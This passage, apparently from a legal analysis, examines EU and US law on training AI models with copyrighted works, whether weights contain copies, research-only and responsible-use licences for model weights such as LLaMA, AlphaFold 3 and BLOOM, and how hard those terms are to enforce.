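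He nevertheless gave his view in case the judges wanted it. Article 4, he thought, generally permits people to use protected works to train large language models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two limits that he set on this:

- **Lawful access.** Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protections.
- **Opt-outs.** Developers must respect machine-readable reservations. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which parts of a website to avoid, and Google-Extended, Google's own setting for refusing such uses.

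Szpunar thinks website terms may also be enough if current crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages) can reliably interpret them. His test is close to the Hamburg appeal court's, but it should help photographers more as software improves. The limit on pirate sources resembles the American ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which separated lawful training from the unlawful acquisition of books. In Europe, however, the Article 4 exception itself requires lawful access, so a developer that trains on pirated books can't use it to defend the training copies.

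The rest of the opinion deals with chatbots that fetch articles from the web to answer questions. Szpunar thinks this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or other block, or if its answer follows an article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. Rijo reports that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who make articles freely accessible implicitly agree to this use.

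The opinion is not a judgment. Cornelißen notes that the court often follows its advocates general, but if it follows this one on admissibility, it will not rule on training. Szpunar (2026) also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that he will sometimes give "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions. A referral in the LAION case would raise the exceptions more directly, because nobody disputes that LAION downloaded Kneschke's picture.

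Opt-outs also matter less if rightsholders can't risk using them. A small news site, for example, may have a legal right to opt out but depend on Google for its readers. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion and says that 18 have no source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but he says no competition authority has found that they can.

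The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, warned instead in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals offer AI as a service. The society doubted that this would solve the problems of creators' consent or the distribution of revenue. The two concerns are compatible, because a strong opt-out might favour the companies that can pay for licences, while a weak one would leave publishers with nothing to sell.

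### Does the trained model contain a copy?

Article 4 may allow the copies a developer makes during training but not a copy that remains in the finished model. Szpunar's opinion therefore discusses the trained model separately from the stages before and during training. A photographer's copyright can give her a claim over the weights only if they contain her photograph, because anyone who copies or distributes the model is then also copying or distributing the photograph.

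Two courts reached different conclusions in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court rejected both arguments and held that the weights contained copies of the lyrics, even though these existed only as numbers, because people could get the words back out.

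The Munich court accepted that the mining exception can cover copies made while preparing training data. It did not extend the exception to lyrics the model had memorised, because those copies no longer served any analysis and interfered with the songwriters' ability to earn money from their work. OpenAI could still appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty licenses photographs, and Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures it found through LAION's dataset. As in the leaf example, a company had followed a nonprofit's links and made its own copies. But Getty dropped its claim about the training copies during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

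Getty then argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty did not claim that the weights stored its pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument, holding that a model which has never stored or reproduced a copyright work isn't an infringing copy of it. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

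| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| What was the work? | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Did the owner claim that the weights stored it? | Yes, and showed that the model could reproduce it | No |
| Did the court find a copy in the weights? | Yes | No |

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court had evidence of memorised lyrics, while the London court was not asked to find memorised photographs. The courts also applied different laws. Since a model may memorise only some of its training data, each work's owner may have to show that the model memorised it.

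The student's model only names diseases and can't be prompted to draw a leaf, so the leaf laboratory would struggle to show that the model contains any of the laboratory's photographs. If it doesn't, the laboratory can't use copyright in the photographs to stop the company from selling its app. The student may have rights of her own in the weights.

An image generator is riskier for the company that downloads it. If the model can reproduce one of the laboratory's photographs, a court that follows the Munich court could find that the company copied the photograph by downloading the weights. The company would then be liable for using the photograph without permission, but not for breaking the laboratory's research-only terms, because it never accepted them. If someone else owned the copyright in the photograph, that owner would have the claim instead of the laboratory.

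The mining exceptions might not protect a research organisation in this position either. A university could lawfully copy photographs under Article 3, train a model on them and still infringe copyright by publishing weights that contain some of the photographs. The exception doesn't cover offering works to the public. Storing the original files securely wouldn't protect the copies in a model that anyone can download.

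### The AI Act and possible reform

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its own research exclusion. It does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also generally does not cover research and testing done before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The word "sole" makes this exclusion narrower than the research purpose that the Hamburg courts accepted. LAION could rely on the copyright exception even though companies used its dataset, but a company that puts a university's model into a commercial product can't claim that the product exists only for research. The exclusion is also no defence to a copyright claim, because copyright falls under a separate law.

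Companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. These duties apply even if the company releases its weights under an open licence. They would not cover the leaf app, because its model does only one thing.

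According to the AI Act's recitals, the copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place, so that a company can't gain an advantage by training in a country with looser rules. It is less clear whether EU copyright law itself applies to training abroad, a question Szpunar's opinion also addresses. Getty's difficulties in London show why the place of training matters. A company could, for example, follow a link in a German dataset, copy the picture onto an American server and sell the model in France.

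Cornelißen reports that Szpunar pointed to the published summaries when he considered how rightsholders could check whether developers respect their opt-outs. A photographer can learn from a summary that a company used a large image dataset, but she may still not know whether the company downloaded her picture or when. The duty to respect opt-outs also does not require a company to trace research-only terms through earlier datasets and models, so a developer could honour every robots.txt file without knowing what conditions a university attached to its data.

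Technical standards for opt-outs are developing faster than the legislation. Cornelißen describes a shared robots.txt signal for opting out of AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. Websites would not have to block each company's crawler separately, but the signal doesn't cover chatbots that fetch articles to answer questions.

Preiss reported in September 2026 that the European Commission was considering whether to revise the copyright rules. The directive provides for a review no earlier than June 2026. According to its recitals, rightsholders should not be compensated when researchers mine their work, because only research bodies benefit from Article 3 and any harm is therefore minimal. That assumption deserves attention because it has become less plausible since companies began training commercial models with the help of research datasets.

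LAION's supporters can reply that its copying did photographers little harm, and that any company using the links still has to respect opt-outs. This is a good defence of the research exception if photographers can find out which companies copied their pictures and act against them. Otherwise, the restriction on commercial mining has little practical effect, and paying the people whose work researchers copy would not fix that. The Commission would help photographers more by making companies disclose which links they followed and when.

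## Can model weights be released for research only?

The student in the leaf example posted her model with no terms. She could have released the weights for research only, as Meta did in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each. Within about a week, anyone could download the LLaMA weights. Google DeepMind has since controlled its AlphaFold 3 weights more closely, but companies can now freely use several similar models. If a company gets restricted weights from someone else, the publisher may have no claim against that company under US law.

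### Meta's first LLaMA

Meta offered LLaMA on 24 February 2023 to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations. They had to request access and agree to a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. CyberScoop reported that Meta would approve applicants case by case. LLaMA's weights were valuable because it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests, and OpenAI had never released GPT-3's weights.

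A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub.

Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown notices, which ask a website to remove material that infringes copyright. GitHub applied one notice from Meta (2023) to a network of 403 repositories, because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed in the same way. The legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2025) write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. Meta's notices also relied on its owning a copyright in the material, which is doubtful for the weights themselves.

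Researchers at Stanford had meanwhile fine-tuned LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. They announced the result, a small chatbot called Alpaca, on 13 March. A company that wanted to sell Alpaca would have had to consider both Meta's noncommercial licence for the weights and OpenAI's ban on using its models' answers to develop competing models.

On 18 July 2023, less than five months after releasing its previous language model for research only, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. The timing doesn't prove that the leak caused the change, since a company may also choose a commercial licence to attract developers. But by then the research-only condition mainly hindered companies that were careful enough to obey it.

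### Research-only releases in 2026

Some publishers still release weights for research only, and several of the clearest examples are in biology. Google DeepMind, for example, gives away the weights of AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome, on different terms for each. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them, including drugs. AlphaGenome predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes.

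| | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the weights? | Noncommercial organisations, for noncommercial work | The same |
| May a user pass them on? | Only within their own organisation | Yes, for noncommercial use and with the terms attached |
| May a user train a similar model on the predictions? | No | The terms class such a model as a derivative and restrict it like the original |
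| May a company use the code? | Yes | Yes |

Both sets of terms restrict who can use the model as well as the purpose. A company can't use either model, even for research that it plans to publish and give away. EvolutionaryScale, which makes the protein model ESM3, instead defines noncommercial use by its purpose. Its *Community License Agreement* excludes uses that help develop a product for sale and services that provide the model's outputs.

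Google DeepMind controls access to the AlphaFold 3 weights more tightly. Its request form asks for the applicant's organisation and a web page confirming that the organisation exists. Google aims to answer within three business days. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier specific to the request, and Google may keep records of who downloaded it. Some universities leave the application to their researchers. Monash University says its computing service supplies the software and reference data but not the weights, so that each user has to learn the legal limits.

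Research under these terms can be useful to everyone, including companies. For example, *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answer on different computer chips. Switching between two generations of Google's chips changed which structure ranked first in 18 per cent of 300 predictions, although the structures themselves barely changed. Pazienza released the predictions for noncommercial use and did not redistribute the weights.

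AlphaGenome's terms are closer to the UBMTA's rule that a recipient may give modified cells to other nonprofits on equally protective terms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) requires anyone who sends the weights privately to make sure the recipient is a noncommercial organisation. But the terms also seem to allow public posting with a notice attached, so a company could download the weights even though the notice forbids it to use the model.

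### Building another AlphaFold 3

A publisher can lose control of what its file does even if it keeps the file secure. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. When DeepMind announced the model in May 2024, it did not release the code or weights, and many scientists objected. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that DeepMind released the weights on 11 November, for noncommercial use only.

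By the end of that year, a team at MIT had built Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy that companies could use. A group of PhD students developed it in four months, according to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*. They needed far more computing power than an academic laboratory usually has, and got some of it from the US Department of Energy and a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics. One of the developers, Jeremy Wohlwend, said that industry researchers' use of such models could teach developers how to improve them. Developers give up that feedback when they release a model for research only.

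Other groups did the same. Chai Discovery released Chai-1, and the Chinese company ByteDance released Protenix in January 2025. ByteDance claimed that a February 2026 version of Protenix outperformed AlphaFold 3 on several benchmarks with a similar model size and the same training data cutoff, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). The OpenFold Consortium, led from Columbia University, launched OpenFold3 in October 2025. Companies could use it to develop drugs, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. In March 2026 the consortium also published its training data so that others could retrain the model from scratch.

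Someone has since converted the weights of seven such models to run in a modified version of AlphaFold 3's own code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code page now puts that code under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence, which allows this. All seven models also have licences that allow commercial use, so a company can run Google DeepMind's code commercially with somebody else's weights. The page that offers the converted weights, *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, says AlphaFold 3's own weights "are not here and will not be".

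These groups did not have to break Google's terms because they could train on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that anyone may use commercially. A company that reads about a protein in a paper and makes it without the original cells is in a similar position under the UBMTA. The restriction on AlphaFold 3 probably delayed commercial use and made it more expensive, but Google could not have prevented these models by screening applicants more carefully.

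One approved user can leak a model file in an afternoon at almost no cost, but a team that wants to reproduce the model needs enough published detail, suitable training data, expertise and computing power. A restriction therefore lasts longest when at least one of these is scarce, for example when the publisher trained the model on hospital records that nobody else can get.

### What rights does a publisher have in weights?

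Henderson and Lemley argue that terms on AI models may be largely unenforceable. Copyright probably doesn't protect weights, so the publisher may own nothing it can license. They add that some US courts refuse to let a contract replace a missing copyright, and that even a valid contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it.

US copyright may not protect model weights, because it requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets each weight. Henderson and Lemley compare this with prompting an image generator, which the US Copyright Office generally does not consider enough to make someone the author of the picture. US copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a method for turning inputs into outputs.

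A publisher could reply that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that few people could read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. The distinction is reasonable, but developers make many choices that shape a model, and a court might find those choices creative enough for copyright protection. The code that runs the model is more likely to be protected, but this helps the publisher very little because users can usually run the weights with other code.

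The contract argument is harder to dismiss. Courts generally enforce terms that a user must click to accept, but they are less willing to enforce terms that are merely posted on a website. Even accepted terms may be pre-empted, meaning overridden by federal law, because contract law is state law and the federal Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about when a contract creates such rights.

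- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings, even though copyright doesn't protect such facts. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who agree to it, while copyright affects everyone.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by a website that had transcribed song lyrics it did not own. The site accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that the claim duplicated copyright.
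- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California, William Alsup, rejected claims against a company that had collected public posts from the social network X. He thought X was using its terms to create a private copyright system. He distinguished mass terms like these from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate.

*ProCD* is the closest of these cases to a research-only model, because it also concerned a noncommercial condition on material without copyright. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts that follow it would almost certainly enforce such a condition on weights if the only objection were that it duplicates copyright. Some other courts more readily enforce terms that require payment, and they might treat the condition as one. But Henderson and Lemley point out that a noncommercial term excludes companies even if they would pay, and that a publisher who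 wants money can ask for it instead.

Alsup's distinction suggests that a publisher would be safer with a signed agreement for a named project, like UK Biobank's, than with terms that thousands of people click to accept. A signed agreement would also make it clearer whether the university is bound. AlphaGenome's terms require users to confirm that they have authority to accept for their organisation, but clicking doesn't necessarily give a researcher that authority.

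Trade secret law can apply to people who signed no agreement. In the United States, someone can be liable for using a secret if they knew, or should have known, that it reached them through a breach of confidence. This claim is strong for weights that a company keeps on its own servers and weaker for weights it gives to any suitable academic who asks, though AlphaFold 3's ban on sharing strengthens it. AlphaGenome's weights can hardly be secret if users may post them publicly. Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, and a secret generally loses protection once it is widely available.

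The EU, unlike the United States, grants a separate right to database makers who invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. This right might protect a training set, but it fits weights poorly. The EU defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others. The right also generally belongs only to European makers, so an American publisher might not qualify even if its weights did.

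Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce its terms. This is weak evidence that the terms are unenforceable, since universities hardly ever sue over material transfer agreements either. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies avoid suing because they collect training data from other people's websites, often against those sites' terms, and a ruling that strengthened such terms could be used against them.

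Other scholars start from the contracts. McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) describes them as a workaround that AI companies use to decide who benefits from what a model learns. Companies have reason to keep writing these terms even if they lose on the copyright question. Newman and Sawicki's *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. A penalty would matter because users may obey a term that no court would uphold.

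### One model, three users

Suppose a US publisher releases a model through a gate like AlphaFold 3's. Anna, a university researcher, accepts the terms, downloads the weights and reposts them without the terms. Ben finds them, fine-tunes the model to answer questions about crop diseases and posts his version under the Apache-2.0 licence. Carol's company downloads Ben's version and sells access to it.

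| Legal basis | Anna, who reposted the weights | Ben, who fine-tuned them | Carol, who sells access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A good claim, unless a court finds the terms pre-empted | None, unless he accepted the terms | None, unless she accepted the terms |
| Copyright, if it protects weights | Infringement, for distributing copies without permission | Infringement, for copying and changing the weights | Infringement, for copying Ben's version |
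| Copyright, if it doesn't | None | None | None |
| Trade secret | Possible, if the terms required secrecy | Possible, if he should have known of the breach and the weights were still secret | As for Ben, but the weights are less likely to be secret by then |
| EU database right | Doubtful, and only for what she did in the EU | The same | The same |

Whether copyright protects the weights would matter most. If it does, Ben's label doesn't help Carol, because he had no right to give her permission. She could be liable even if she had never heard of the publisher. If it doesn't, the publisher's best claim is against Anna, who may have very little money, while Carol keeps the profits. The publisher might have a better claim against Ben or Carol if one of them persuaded Anna to break her promise.

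Some publishers try to close this gap by broadening their terms. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, for a family of language models, apply to the weights "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". AlphaGenome's terms treat using the weights as accepting the terms. If Anna had left a notice of such terms in the folder and Ben had read it, the publisher could argue that he agreed by using the model.

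That argument also depends partly on copyright. If the weights are protected, Ben needs the publisher's permission and has to accept its conditions. If they aren't, he can argue that he needed no permission and never accepted the publisher's offer. A court might still decide that he agreed, but a definition in a contract can't bind him by itself.

Ben's fine-tuning doesn't help him much under any of these theories. His version probably still contains most of what the publisher's model learned, and copyright normally covers adaptations as well as exact copies. He might own rights in the data he added, but those rights would not entitle him to use the rest.

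### Training on a model's answers

Suppose Dan, one of Carol's customers, never sees the weights. He sends the model a million questions, records the answers and trains a new model to give similar ones. This method, called distillation, is usually much cheaper than training the first model, and Dan's model may contain none of the publisher's weights.

AI companies commonly restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop other models. OpenAI's terms ban using outputs to develop competing models. The Llama 2 licence banned using outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban a year later in Llama 3.1, and instead required developers to begin the name of a model built with Llama outputs with "Llama".

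Copyright is even less likely to protect a model's answers than its weights. The US Copyright Office doesn't register material that a machine produced without enough human creativity, and many AI companies assign whatever rights they have in the answers to the user. The remaining option is a contract, which can bind the person who asked the questions but not a stranger who finds the answers in a public dataset. Carol's terms might bind Dan, but he has no contract with the original publisher.

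Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing models are the terms most likely to fail. Like the website in *ML Genius*, an AI company that imposes such a ban is trying to control copying of text it doesn't own. Courts may also object to a contract that forbids competition. AI companies often defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, which makes it awkward for them to forbid others to learn from their models' answers.

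A provider that keeps its weights can monitor users and cut them off, even if its terms are weak. OpenAI, for example, can see how many questions an account sends and close the account. If Dan had downloaded the weights and asked his questions on his own computer, the publisher couldn't have monitored them. In early 2025 OpenAI and others accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs, because the two companies' models gave similar answers. That similarity doesn't show who collected the training data or what terms that person had accepted.

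In biology, restrictions on outputs resemble reach-through terms. A scientist may publish AlphaFold 3's prediction of how a drug binds to a protein, but must include Google's terms, which forbid commercial use. These terms restrict more than the UBMTA, biologists' standard contract, which doesn't limit the use of what people learn from cells. Google doesn't claim to own the drug. But a company that reads the paper may not have agreed to the terms, and it can run Boltz or Protenix to get a prediction without them.

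### Comparing weights with a cell line

A researcher can share a cell line without permission, just as they can share model weights. But the recipient has to keep the cells alive, and the cells may change or become contaminated, as happened in Robert Gallo's laboratory. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, every copy is exact, and a million people can download them without using up the original.

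The law also treats cells and weights differently. A provider that shares cells under the UBMTA still owns them, so it may have a claim against a company that never signed the agreement. A publisher of weights can write "we retain ownership" in its terms, but it has sent no physical object for Carol to return. Unless copyright or another right covers the weights, that clause may not bind her.

Approval is still useful because it records who received the weights and what they promised. A publisher that releases weights without requiring approval has no list of recipients and no evidence that any of them saw the terms. The identifier in each AlphaFold 3 file makes copies easier to trace than most records of cell lines do. If a copy appears online, Google may be able to tell whose request it came from, though not whether that person leaked it or someone stole it from them. Users who know that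 a copy might be traced to them could also be more careful.

The identifier may not survive for long. People routinely convert weights from one file format to another, as the package of seven protein models shows, and an identifier stored alongside the weights could be lost in the process. Fine-tuning might remove one stored in the weights themselves. Google would then be unable to tell which approved recipient was the source of a leaked copy.

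## Do responsible-use licences change how models are used?

A responsible-use licence lets anyone, including a company, use and sell a model but forbids specific harmful uses, such as impersonating people. Tens of thousands of models carry one, but there is little evidence on whether these licences change how people use the models. In the best-known violation, researchers linked to China's military built on Meta's Llama, and outsiders learned of it because the researchers published papers.

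In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Danish Contractor and colleagues argued that developers should be able to write their own view of acceptable use into a legally enforceable licence, to complement legislation.

### BLOOM's thirteen forbidden uses

BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, was one of the first large models to carry a responsible-use licence. BigScience (2022) called the licence a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Versions that restrict only harmful uses and allow commercial use are known as OpenRAIL licences.

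The BLOOM licence is free and allows commercial use, but its list of forbidden uses has thirteen entries. For example, users may not use the model to break any applicable law, harass or impersonate people, interpret medical results, or predict for the police whether someone will commit a crime. They also may not publish the model's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

Suppose the student in the leaf example had released her model on terms like BLOOM's. The company could sell its app, but it would have to do three things:

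1. Include the list of forbidden uses, as an enforceable term, in any agreement it makes with its users.
2. Tell users that the list applies, and give a copy of the licence to anyone who receives the model.
3. Mark the files it changed and keep the existing copyright notices.

The first duty comes from the flow-down clause, which requires the company to pass the licence's list of use restrictions on to its users. This applies even if the company keeps the weights on its own server and farmers only send in photographs, because the BLOOM licence counts online access as distribution. The company may add its own terms as long as it keeps the list.

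Suppose an insurer buys access to the model and uses it to reject farmers' claims automatically. The BLOOM licence forbids fully automated decisions that adversely affect a person's legal rights, so the insurer would probably be in breach. A research-only restriction would have excluded both the company and the insurer, whereas the BLOOM licence allows both to use the model and forbids only the automatic rejections.

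This makes a breach harder to detect. Anyone can find an app that is on sale, but the insurer runs the model on its own computers, perhaps years after the student released it. A farmer sees only a letter refusing the claim. Screening applicants before release, as Google does for AlphaFold 3, would not help much, because the insurer might have planned an acceptable use when it applied.

The BLOOM licence also treats a model distilled from BLOOM's outputs as a derivative, so its developer must pass on the use restrictions even if the new model contains none of BLOOM's weights. Like reach-through terms in biology, the clause covers what people make using the licensed material, but BigScience asks for no royalty and claims no ownership of the outputs.

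### Llama's separate policy and its 700 million users

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes a separate document, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, part of the contract. The policy's list of forbidden uses is longer than BLOOM's and differs from it in some surprising ways.

| | BLOOM | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the licence exclude any companies? | No | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; those based in the EU may not use the models that handle images as well as text |
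| Does the list mention military use? | No | Yes, it forbids it |
| Does the list mention law enforcement? | Yes, it forbids generating information for it | No |
| What must a distributor do? | Impose the list on users as an enforceable term | Supply the licence, and not "allow others" to break the policy |
| What happens after a breach? | The licence has no general termination clause | Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model |

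The 700-million-user threshold in Meta's Llama licences restricts companies by size, regardless of whether their use is harmful. Fortune (2023) reported it in the terms of Llama 2, which Meta was promoting as open source. For Llama 4, the threshold applies to a company's users in the calendar month before the release. A start-up that passes 700 million users a year later may therefore keep using that version, while a company that was already larger must ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason.

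Some developers do pass on the original model's terms. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model built on Llama, repeats Meta's list of prohibited uses with "Bode" in place of "Llama". It also keeps Meta's email address for reporting violations, so complaints about Bode would go to Meta, which did not release it.

### More models, but a smaller share

Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face for *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), and again for *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025).

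| Date | Models with a RAIL licence | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| May 2025 | About 78,000 | 12.1% |

The last count is an estimate based on the percentage and the 2025 paper's figure of almost 650,000 licensed models. The number of RAIL models nearly doubled in 16 months, while their share halved. The real fall in share may be larger, because the 2025 category seems to include other licences with use restrictions, such as Llama's, which the earlier study counted separately. In 2025, 61.5 per cent of licensed models had an ordinary open-source licence.

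These counts don't show how many developers chose the restrictions. Much of the early growth came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose licence requires every derivative to include "at minimum" the same restrictions (*CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*). Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and labels the new model with the correct licence adds one to the total, whether or not they agree with the restrictions.

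Many developers do not pass licence terms on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face were built from which others. Licences tended to become more permissive from one generation to the next, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms. For example, models with a Llama 3 licence tended to come earlier in a lineage than models labelled Apache-2.0. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open-source licences outweighs the pressure to comply. Developers pass on even fewer terms when they build models into applications. A 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found that AI-specific licences carried over from model to application only 4.2 per cent of the time.

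A new licence can keep the original restrictions. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists a RAIL licence followed by a non-RAIL licence as a conflict, on the grounds that the second omits the restrictions. But a developer may use a different licence that includes them. For example, Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* includes a section of prohibited uses to match Stable Diffusion's, and its publisher recommends it only for derivatives of that model.

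### What developers say about the terms

McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released models or software under responsible-use licences. The developers wanted to share their work openly but worried about what people would do with it. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team did not have. Another decided against modifying an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart. These interviews can help explain why developers adopt such licences, but they don't show whether users read them.

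A little evidence comes from users. In its *BigScience RAIL Guide*, the Korean company SK Telecom tells its developers to state the use restrictions, apply them to derivative models, and consult its open-source office before building a service on a language model. A large company with staff to check licences may therefore change its plans because of one.

The terms can also obstruct harmless work. When yjernite invited comments for BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography objected to the rule on disclosing machine-generated text. Linguistic steganography hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Labelling that text as machine-generated could reveal where the message is hidden, so the rule affected the whole field.

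### ChatBIT and the military ban

In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of whom worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

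Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta vice president, Joelle Pineau, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, calling their 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or whether anyone had put it into service.

It is unclear which licence the ChatBIT team broke. Reuters identified the base model as Llama 2 but gave the release date of the first LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* also mentions Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first LLaMA. If the team used the first LLaMA, it may have worked from a leaked copy. A licence that banned only commercial use would not have stopped the team, because a military institute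 does not sell products.

The Jamestown Foundation describes two other projects that are clearer cases, because both used Llama 2. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, and reported that this improved results by 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using it to simulate forces in training exercises. The foundation calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers". Llama was also being studied for police work in Zhejiang province, a use that BLOOM's list would probably have forbidden.

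All these projects became known through the researchers' own papers. Meta would have found little evidence of a laboratory that used Llama and published nothing. Even after discovering such use, Meta's right to end the licence would do very little to stop a foreign military, which already has the model file and has no reason to obey a court in California.

The same month, Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, announced that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Scale AI, for example, was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. NDTV described this as an exception to Meta's ban and reported that it also covered similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*,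 added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the EU's institutions.

The Llama 4 policy, which Meta issued between the two announcements, still forbids military use and contains no exception. But Meta now accepts the use of Llama to plan a military operation if the planner works for an American ally on its list, so whether this use is acceptable depends on who the user is.

### Has anyone enforced one of these licences?

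McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had not tested the clauses, and Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over such terms. Neither these scholars nor the reports on ChatBIT describe a developer revoking a licence because of a forbidden use.

A company could also revoke a licence without announcing it. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Its *Meta Transparency Report* found that Meta discloses neither how it enforces its use policy nor how often. Meta would have earned the points for both disclosures just by reporting that it does no enforcement. The public therefore can't tell whether anyone at Meta acts on reported violations.

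A licence's wording affects what a developer could do about a forbidden use. BLOOM's copyright licence is "irrevocable", though subject to the licence's terms, so BigScience would have to argue that the use was never covered. A later licence from BigCode, a project that builds models for writing code, makes this argument easier because obeying its list of forbidden uses is an explicit condition of the permission. Meta has a simpler option, because Llama's licence includes a termination clause. But if copyright doesn't protect model weights, even a clear condition may not bind someone who never agreed to it.

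BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These terms might work for a model on BigScience's own servers, but they have no practical effect on a copy that someone runs offline.

### Vague terms and private rules

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), criticised the flow-down clause in the general version of BLOOM's licence. It requires distributors to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision", but does not require them to enforce anything or specify who could. If the insurer misused the leaf model, the company would have met its obligation by putting the restrictions in its contract, and could ignore the breach to keep a paying customer. The student might have no contract with the insurer to enforce. Mitchell wondered how much the drafters wanted to stop unethical uses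 and how much they wanted to express concern about them.

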